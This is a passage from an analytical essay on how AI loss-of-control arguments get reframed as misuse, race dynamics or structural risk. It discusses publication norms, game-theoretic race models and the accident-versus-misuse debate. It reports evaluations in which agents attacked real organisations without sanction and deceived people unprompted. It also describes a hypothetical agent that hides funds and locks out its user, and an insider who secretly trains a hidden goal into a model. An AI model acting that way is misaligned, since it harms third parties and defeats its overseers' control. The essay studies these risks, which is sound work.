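The occasion was a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and it described its staged release as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security, arguing for openness because attackers would build their own models anyway and defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane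 and Dafoe thought both sides were relying on lessons from computer security, where conditions might differ from those in AI.

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers gain from publication. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the result themselves or learned it from each other, or if they cannot understand or apply it. Publication therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Researchers often say that some other group will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

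Defenders may also have known already, or be unable to use what they learn. For them, it also matters how many more people will start working on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how much it costs to spread. These factors usually favour publishing a software flaw, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically, and attackers may well have found the flaw on their own. Nuclear engineering is at the other extreme, because a uranium centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Locks are closer to AI than software is. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

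Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to repair than code. They describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. The weakness was that people recognise each other by voice, and nobody would want to "patch" that. Detection software might help, but attackers can learn to evade it. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news, found that articles that had passed a detector were harder to catch afterwards. Checking calls for synthetic voices would also mean monitoring innocent people. The defenders are often large technology companies with their own AI researchers, who could probably make the same discoveries without a published paper.

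They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They rely mostly on examples and analogies, which give better support for why AI might differ from software than for how often publication does harm. They also leave aside the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh a loss of security. The later dispute over releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, involves many of the same considerations.

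Shevlane and Dafoe limit their analysis to intentional use and exclude unsafe defects and structural risk. Nothing in the paper suggests that it began as an argument about loss of control. An appendix considers unintended harm and observes that the danger then comes from a deficiency in the technology, so "a key solution will be fixing the technology itself". Restricting who can read a paper or use a model does not fix the technology.

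### From forecast to measurement

Much of what the 2018 report said about automated hacking was a forecast at the time. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

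The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), nobody was watching the network for intruders. A set-up error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He expected models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027.

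This greatly strengthens the case for taking misuse seriously. A paper on AI-assisted hacking can now start from a measured ability, which should help at a conference that excludes "purely hypothetical" concerns. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but a person presumably needs less skill to use a model that can do the work alone.

The same result supports one part of the loss-of-control argument, Possibility, because breaking into networks is a source of real power. It provides no evidence for Power-Seeking, because the models were following AISI's instructions when they attacked the network.

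### When every user means well

Applying the removal test to misuse means imagining a world without ill-intentioned users. The wholesaler story already has none, so removing them would not change the agent's reason to hide its accounts.

AISI supplied a small real example. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge as part of a routine evaluation, partly to learn whether criminals could misuse such models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Nobody at AISI wanted this. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that some agents also deceived people without being told to, apparently because deception helped with the task.

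AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters, and it could not tell when, or whether, they understood that their targets were real. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so people could still stop the agents. The episode is good evidence that an agent can cause trouble that no user intended, but much weaker evidence that an agent would try to gain lasting power.

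A misuse account keeps weaker versions of Possibility and Incentives, because a system that only answers questions could be enough for a terrorist. It drops Alignment Difficulty and requires something close to the opposite, since a criminal wants a system that reliably does what he asks. It also drops Power-Seeking, because the ambition is the user's, not the system's. Disempowerment and Catastrophe can still hold if the user is a tyrant or releases an engineered plague, although Carlsmith's estimate excludes such cases.

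Remedies for misuse have the same gap. In September 2026 OpenAI described its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which include training the model to refuse dangerous requests. When the company tested attempts to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and the company monitors more of the conversation.

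The wholesaler would pass all of these checks because it is a legitimate business with no history of crime, and no filter would flag a request to build up cash reserves. Knowing more about the customer would not help, because the fault lies in what the agent is trying to achieve. In its own documents, OpenAI reports Astra's improvement at staying within its authorised scope under alignment, separately from the company's measures against dangerous users.

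### Measures that serve both concerns

Some precautions against misuse also help with loss of control, most clearly capability testing. A developer that knows its model can break into a hardened network has reason to worry about both theft of the model and what the model might do unasked. AISI's July evaluation was meant to measure what agents could do for an attacker, but it also exposed behaviour nobody requested.

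Security around model weights is another, because measures that stop a spy from copying a model out of a developer's computers may also stop the model from copying itself out. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* lists monitoring and "egress controls", which limit what can leave a network, among OpenAI's defences. If similar controls had kept the wholesaler's agent from running copies on rented machines, revoking its access would have done much more good.

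These measures give people more time and limit damage, which is very valuable if those in charge use the time well, but they do not give a system better goals. A test can show what a model is able to do when asked without showing what it will do unobserved, and security designed to block outsiders is less effective against an agent that already has access. A misuse paper that recommends testing and secure weights therefore keeps some of the remedies for the original threat, even if it never mentions that threat.

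### "Accident" and "misuse"

Safety researchers often divide AI risk into accidents and misuse. David Krueger, one of the safety researchers who signed the FAccT community's 2023 statement, argues that they should stop in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk). He thinks neither word describes the most likely existential catastrophe. "Misuse" suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the event, which excuses developers who should have known better. Krueger expects the people responsible to be somewhat selfish and to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. He considers most of the danger structural, like climate change.

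Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that when people talk about a product, "accident" often does assign blame. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, and people blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault. He agreed that "accident" can sound blameless when no product is involved. Krueger called this a good point but worried that "accident" would lead people to think developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be careless.

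Shah seems right about much ordinary usage. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, noted in the same discussion that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. But another participant said that road-safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it sounds like an excuse. Ethics reviewers who care about corporate responsibility may hear it that way too.

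Byrnes wanted to keep a way to distinguish between an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on and one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers assume that any warning about human extinction from AI must concern the second case, however often he explains that he means the first. This is one person's impression, but if the assumption is common, audiences may interpret warnings about loss of control as warnings about misuse even when the author doesn't frame them that way.

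Krueger later clarified that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only possibilities, and Byrnes agreed with that objection. Byrnes imagined a war in which each side's AI fights as instructed and humanity dies in the crossfire, without either side necessarily being malicious.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the words "accident" and "misuse" to settle both who deserves blame and whether the system did what people intended. Only the second question determines whether a recast paper is faithful to the original argument. An author could replace "accident" with "corporate recklessness" throughout a paper, as many FAccT reviewers would prefer, and still fully explain why the agent hid the money. The version with the crooked treasurer cannot explain the agent's behavior.

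### Three hard cases

Suppose the treasurer orders the agent to hide a million pounds from the auditors. The agent does so, then changes the passwords so that he cannot confess and return the money. Hiding the money is misuse, but locking him out is not, because he did not want it. Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion of Krueger's essay, would classify mixed cases as accidents. His example is a would-be dictator who cannot control his AI, so his intentions no longer affect the outcome. That classification fits the dictator, but the treasurer's agent did hide the money as he intended, so it seems better to classify the two harms separately. If the agent would also have locked out an honest treasurer who gave it a lawful instruction, the crime has little to do with the loss of control.

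A program can go further than its user wanted without pursuing a goal. Shevlane and Dafoe mention the Morris worm, which a graduate student released onto computer networks believing it to be harmless. It spread far more aggressively than he expected, so he lost control of it, but only in the everyday sense.

An executive might recklessly release an agent that she knows concealed its actions in testing, because a delay would reduce sales. She does not want anyone to suffer, so this is not misuse, and Krueger would certainly refuse to call it an accident. Carlsmith's Alignment Difficulty premise already covers her case. A paper about her conduct could keep all six of his premises if it also explained what the agent does after release. Bensinger warned that a label such as "recklessness" can shift attention from what the agent does to the developer's state of mind. Researchers who do not feel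 reckless may then conclude they have nothing to worry about.

Human carelessness and a system's own behaviour can contribute separately to the same event. Help Net Security describes three incidents in which mistakes in test set-up let Anthropic's models reach real organisations' computers. The oldest model recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. The newest also recognised this and stopped, although it had already gone further than Anthropic would have liked. Three incidents are too few to compare the models fairly, but they show why fixing the set-up and improving the model are different jobs.

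The last case is an engineer at an AI company who secretly trains a model to follow his private instructions. This is misuse as long as he can still stop the model, because he intended the goals it pursues. To his colleagues it looks like loss of control, because they did not intend those goals and the model resists their attempts to correct it. Vetting customers will not catch him, but screening staff and limiting their access might. ITPro reports that OpenAI has a programme for insider risks. Tests for hidden goals would help against both this kind of misuse and loss of control, since an examiner need not know whether a saboteur or faulty training put the goal there. A model that has learned to conceal its aims from everyone else at the company may also conceal them from the engineer, leaving nobody in control of it.

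## Races: blaming competition between developers

Framing an AI catastrophe as the result of a race puts the blame on the pressure facing everyone who builds AI, instead of on a malicious user. Competition can lead to a disaster even if every participant would have preferred more caution. This framing suits an ethics conference better than misuse does in one respect, because it makes companies and governments answerable for what they release. It also requires less speculation than a rogue-agent scenario, since anyone can see that AI companies compete.

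*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which won a prize at the first AIES meeting, is mostly about how people talk about races. It separates the "race narrative" from an actual competitive race. Either can occur without the other, since a politician can announce a race that nobody else is running, and rivals can race without saying so. The abstract mentions some real changes behind the rhetoric, such as industry groups competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and China announcing ambitions for global leadership. It gives two examples of harm, corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict, but doesn't separate the harms of the narrative from those of the race.

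*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines that cites the paper, explains that talk of a race might lead to corner-cutting even without an actual race, because people who believe they are in one come to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for other ways to describe the rush towards powerful AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. The review's own examples of cooperative framing include "AI for Global Good", an idea from a 2017 United Nations telecommunications summit.

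*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the Best Paper Award at AIES 2018. The Partnership on AI, an organisation of leading AI firms, sponsored the award, according to *Best Paper Award* (2018) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its authors both directed research centres at the University of Cambridge, Stephen Cave at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at CSER.

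The name of that second centre might make a reader suspect recasting. The abstract refers to safety but does not mention loss of control or say what an unsafe system would do. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the original argument, because an earlier paper that connects races to uncontrolled AI thanks him for helpful discussions. But he was still writing about races eight years later, as one would expect if he thought they mattered.

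### A model of teams in a hurry

The earlier paper is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It starts from the idea that the first true AIs may be extremely powerful, and dangerous unless people control them carefully. It then sets the details aside and assumes only that a disaster has some probability, which rises as the developer skimps on precautions. The report was not written for an ethics conference, so this simplification was not meant to please ethics reviewers.

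In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by being reckless when *μ* is small.

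Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, while a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*:

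- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*.
- The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, they choose total safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose from a reckless design. More enmity also makes it more dangerous, because each team gains more by beating the others.

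Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting *μ* at 2, an arbitrary choice, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
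| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model. A team will gamble if it knows it is weak, but has less reason to if it doesn't know its own strength. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but public knowledge can even be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

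The practical advice is to build trust, merge projects and favour technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. Secrecy about capability would also help, though Armstrong and colleagues admit that it could undermine the trust needed for agreements. That finding conflicts with the values of a conference with "transparency" in its name, but the model covers only openness about capability. It leaves out the kind of openness most likely to help, which is letting teams inspect each other's precautions.

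### Why copying a rival isn't enough

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (AIES 2019) that this model shows neither how teams adapt over time nor how rewards and punishments might change their behaviour. They proposed a research agenda based on evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy whoever is doing well.

Their preliminary model has two teams competing over many rounds. In each round, a team either follows a safety precaution or ignores it. Following it costs money and slows the team down. Both teams earn income from intermediate products, but a team caught ignoring the precaution earns nothing from its product that round. The first team to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize, unless there is a disaster. The probability of disaster rises in proportion to how often the winner ignored the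 precaution.

In many repeated games, a good strategy is to cooperate first and then copy whatever the other player did last. Han and colleagues found that this often fails in an AI race. Suppose a team advances two steps per round if it works carelessly and one if it works carefully. A team that starts carefully against a careless rival falls one step behind in the first round. It then copies its rival, so both advance two steps per round and the first team never catches up. When the prize was large, teams that always ignored precautions came to dominate under a wide range of conditions.

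Han and colleagues therefore look at ways to change how fast teams advance. Other developers could refuse to share knowledge with a team that breaks a safety agreement, or an institution could exclude that team from shared tools. They also mention cyber-attacks on teams that do not comply, though these could easily start a conflict. The paper is a plan for research and does not show which of these measures would work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers who discuss races still disagree about whether anyone could enforce cooperation.

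Han and colleagues include loss of control in their account of the race, stating that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform a broad range of tasks, might not be friendly to humans if developers fail to control it properly. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the open letter calling for a pause, funded the work. But the abstract is about "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI, and one of the dangers it lists is that the public might reject AI altogether. In the two-team model, a disaster means only that the winner loses its benefits. Nobody outside the race is harmed, so the modelled disaster is much narrower than Carlsmith's Disempowerment.

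### The risk that remains without a race

In both models, a team that takes every precaution has no chance of causing a disaster. This assumption makes the mathematics easier, and the researchers don't defend it as a fact about AI. But it also makes carelessness the only possible source of danger, and the zeros in the table above depend on it.

To see how much this matters, let *h* be the risk that remains when a developer does everything it knows how to do. The chance that the AI works is then *s*(1 − *h*), and the total risk is 1 − *s*(1 − *h*). Suppose that a race holds safety effort at 0.6 and that ending the race raises it to 1. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates:

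| Risk left at full effort (*h*) | Total risk during the race | Total risk once the race ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 90% |

If *h* is 0, ending the race solves the problem. If *h* is 0.3, ending the race removes about half the risk, which would be an enormous achievement but still leave a 30% chance of disaster. If *h* is 0.9, ending the race hardly helps.

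Adding *h* to the model in "Racing to the Precipice" would not change the safety level the teams choose, because it multiplies both the gain and the loss from cutting corners by 1 − *h*. The findings about rivalry would still hold, but the totals for the risk of disaster are too low. With five bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster would be 72% instead of 60% if *h* were 0.3. Merging them into two teams would reduce it to 30%, not to zero. Someone who relied on the original figures could reasonably conclude that diplomacy would be enough and that nobody needed to study how to give AI systems the right goals.

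The wholesaler's agent illustrates *h*, since no competitor was pressing the firm to hurry. The staff could have tested the agent for another year and still missed the fault if they did not know what to look for. A single developer in no hurry can lose control of a system the same way.

A race account keeps Possibility and strengthens Incentives by explaining why a developer would deploy a system it had doubts about. It keeps Alignment Difficulty only as a matter of effort, because safe systems take longer to build and nobody has the time. It usually drops Power-Seeking, since "disaster" in these models could be any serious failure. Even so, competition does better on the removal test than misuse, because a developer without competitors is freer to stop when a test goes badly.

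### Buying time

The calculation above treats *h* as fixed, but people who want to slow AI development can reasonably reply that more time may lower it. Suppose that ending the race gives researchers long enough to reduce *h* from 0.3 to 0.1. Total risk then falls from 58% to 10%, much further than extra care alone would reduce it. On this view, competition is a large part of why the technical problem remains unsolved, so a paper about races still addresses that problem.

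*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) names loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as serious risks, and adds that a commercial race to the bottom can make all of them worse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on prevention can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to advance alignment.

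Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, to check finished models and how the company trains them. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek wider agreement, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

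These proposals keep much more of the original threat model's remedies than a general appeal for cooperation would. An evaluator who can inspect the training process might find a bad goal before deployment, whether or not a race helped cause it. But extra time helps only if people use it to work on the problem. A two-year pause in which companies polished their existing products would not change *h*. Nobody knows how quickly *h* would fall, and Amodei's "year or two" is a judgement.

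Some critics distrust the motives behind these calls. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares and stood to gain from appearing cautious. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the discussion had returned to existential risk at the expense of present dangers, such as military AI that already helps to kill people. This is the familiar charge of distraction, aimed here at a proposal about races, so an author who writes about competition instead of rogue agents may still face it.

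*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, includes a case against slowing down and a reply to it. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge their rivals, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, first author of the 2018 report on malicious use, replies that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps may be right about war, but her argument does not address loss of control, because governments that understand each other perfectly could still be unable to correct their own AI.

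### Does race talk start races?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about rhetoric looks more serious now than it did in 2018. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how the plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance and calls for fewer barriers to innovation. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He thus acknowledged part of the concern about loss of control and used the race as a reason to accept the risk. President Trump has gone further, calling talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China, according to the Associated Press.

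Companies have promoted the same story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and invoked it for every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

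The article is based largely on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is partly the work of Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has been making this argument since 2018. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for which Carlsmith wrote his report. The article nevertheless reports that research centres funded by Open Philanthropy, and officials worried about AGI, helped shape the Biden administration's effort to keep China from reaching AGI first. Some of the people who contributed to the race story were therefore probably worried about catastrophe.

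Whether there is a race to AGI depends on which competitors one means. Transformer finds little sign that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI in the way Washington imagines. China's main AI plan concentrates on spreading useful applications through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The heads of some Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but their companies invest far less than American rivals. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. That race could be enough to discourage a developer from delaying a release.

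Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, object more broadly that a race has a finish line and AI development does not. Knowledge also leaks so quickly, they argue, that a leader's progress tends to help its competitors advance too. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. The obvious exception would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves and a small lead grows into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would compound fast enough for this. Their doubt has become harder to sustain since they wrote in May 2026. By September, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Claude accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions. But rivals have coding agents too, so this does not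 show that anyone's lead will last.

An AI race can be dangerous even if there is no point at which anyone wins, because developers act on what they believe. The post *ai as a trojan horse race*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In one, many developers are going very fast. In the other, going fast is each developer's best selfish choice. Only the second could justify imposing risks on others or giving up on cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that AI development is in the second situation. It argues that racing may not serve even the racer's own interests, because it makes opponents more likely to race and its benefits may be smaller than they look.

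The evidence that race talk causes races is weaker than the evidence that people use it to oppose regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, but this is a prediction. The most direct testimony is an anecdote in Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Competition can also cause race talk. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day that Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and the model's quality prompted new calls for deregulation.

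If the worry is right, recasting loss of control as a race could speed up the race, in addition to leaving things out. A paper written for an ethics audience to help slow a race between nations could give officials another reason to hurry. Authors can reduce this danger by writing about particular companies and what they release, and by saying who is competing and for what.

### Warning and racing at once

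On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticising the company. According to the text in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Anthropic tells the public that AI able to improve itself might escape human control and leave power in few hands, but still "races to build it first". The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Early signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, also signed, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026).

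The main evidence is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment, published in 2023, under which it might have had to pause its own development even while competitors carried on. The statement's organisers also accuse it of trying to weaken proposed laws in California and New York. Exame notes that the letter criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models, so it does not show whether Claude is more or less dangerous than its competitors.

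Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, but Amodei had written in September that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He described Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on the blog thezvi, covers his reply in October to another critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety or security, including delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

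That remark summarises the best argument for joining a race that one considers dangerous. Suppose, again for illustration, that *h* is 0.3. The total risk would be 37% if a careful leader with a safety level of 0.9 won, and 58% if a rival at 0.6 won. The world would be better off with the careful leader, provided that staying ahead did not force it to become less careful. The dropped commitment to pause is evidence that it might. Fortune (2026) reports that an industry researcher who resigned in September thinks Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Staff at a rival could believe the same about themselves, and both companies would then speed up for the sake of safety.

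The statement mentions escape from human control in the same sentence as the race, whereas in the models of Armstrong and Han, danger is simply the result of too little effort. It still assigns responsibility to a particular company, as many ethics researchers would want. A conference paper could do the same in a paragraph by explaining why a system might resist correction, then describing the competition that leads people to deploy it anyway.

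## Structural risk: harm that no single system or person causes

A race between developers is one example of a wider problem, in which circumstances push people into dangerous choices they might never make otherwise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed a "structural perspective" on this problem in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They criticized the habit of sorting every AI risk into accidents and misuse.

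Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both labels draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the system that behaved unexpectedly or the person who used it badly. Governments then concentrate on that step, for example by punishing the culprit or giving engineers ethical guidelines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare AI with the European railways before the First World War. Train schedules interlocked so tightly that countries had to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all, which may have helped to start the war and widen it. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so neither label would fit their part in the war.

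One test of whether a danger is structural is whether it would fall much if a single person behaved differently. Stopping a lone criminal may prevent a crime, but in a structural case somebody else would soon do much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that asking how a slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

### AI and its surroundings

AI can change the conditions in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing them and would then be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would make nuclear war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were unsure how plausible this scenario was, and offered it alongside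 more familiar effects such as monopoly, unemployment and loss of privacy.

Structural conditions also influence how people build AI. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

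*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) extends this argument to the companies that build the most advanced models. It claims that a developer can complete every safety test and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice, because the drift happens through the same procedures that are supposed to prevent it. The evidence is a pattern common to three earlier technological disasters. These cases can show that such drift is possible, but estimating how common it is would also require studying organisations that followed similar procedures without a disaster.

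### Malice, incompetence and incentives

The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives, so structural risk overlaps with the older categories. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk. On this view, it is better to ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures, since it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

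A reader objected to the post's description of the Uber crash as an accident, because the engineers had presumably realised that switching off the brake would make the car less safe. The post's main author largely agreed, and had come to think the whole classification mostly added confusion. The author wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through "a complicated mixture of all three". The discussion also includes a scale borrowed from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. That scale would suit an ethics reviewer who wants to know who was responsible, but it is based on what people knew and leaves out the system's goal.

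A structural account can include loss of control. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists, among risks with structural causes, scenarios in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they have no other way to stay competitive. The incentives explain why people gave the systems so much authority, but what the systems do with it needs a separate explanation.

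The structural perspective is attractive for an ethics conference because Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists and historians to join the discussion, and FAccT asks authors to engage deeply with the social side of computing. But it conflicts with the norm that people are responsible for what machines do. FAccT reviewers would probably agree with Rohin Shah's complaint that "structural" sounds like an excuse, unless the author also explained who created the incentives and who profited from them.

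### Present-day AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) brought this way of thinking to AIES. It cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work on structure, but its main idea comes from the philosopher Toby Ord.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord counts permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. An existential risk *factor* may not cause such a catastrophe by itself, but it makes one more likely or weakens people's ability to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but the countries involved might use nuclear weapons or develop something worse. To take invented figures, if international tension raised the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from 1% to 1.5%, it would add half a percentage point of existential risk, even though tension alone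 could not kill everyone.

This idea allows Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen to write about existential risk using only AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building. Their diagram has present AI on the left, its effects on power and information in the middle, and catastrophes on the right. Coloured arrows connect them. The main routes are these:

| What AI affects | How the danger grows | What it makes more likely |
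|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | Arms races and great-power war | Nuclear and biological catastrophe, unaligned AGI |
| Relations between states and companies | Lobbying and disputes over regulation | Poor political decisions about any risk |
| Relations between states and citizens | Mass surveillance | A stable repressive regime |
| Social media | False beliefs and polarisation | Worse pandemics and climate change, poor political decisions |
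| Biology, directly | Malicious design of pathogens | Biological catastrophe |
| The climate, directly | Emissions from training large models | Environmental catastrophe |

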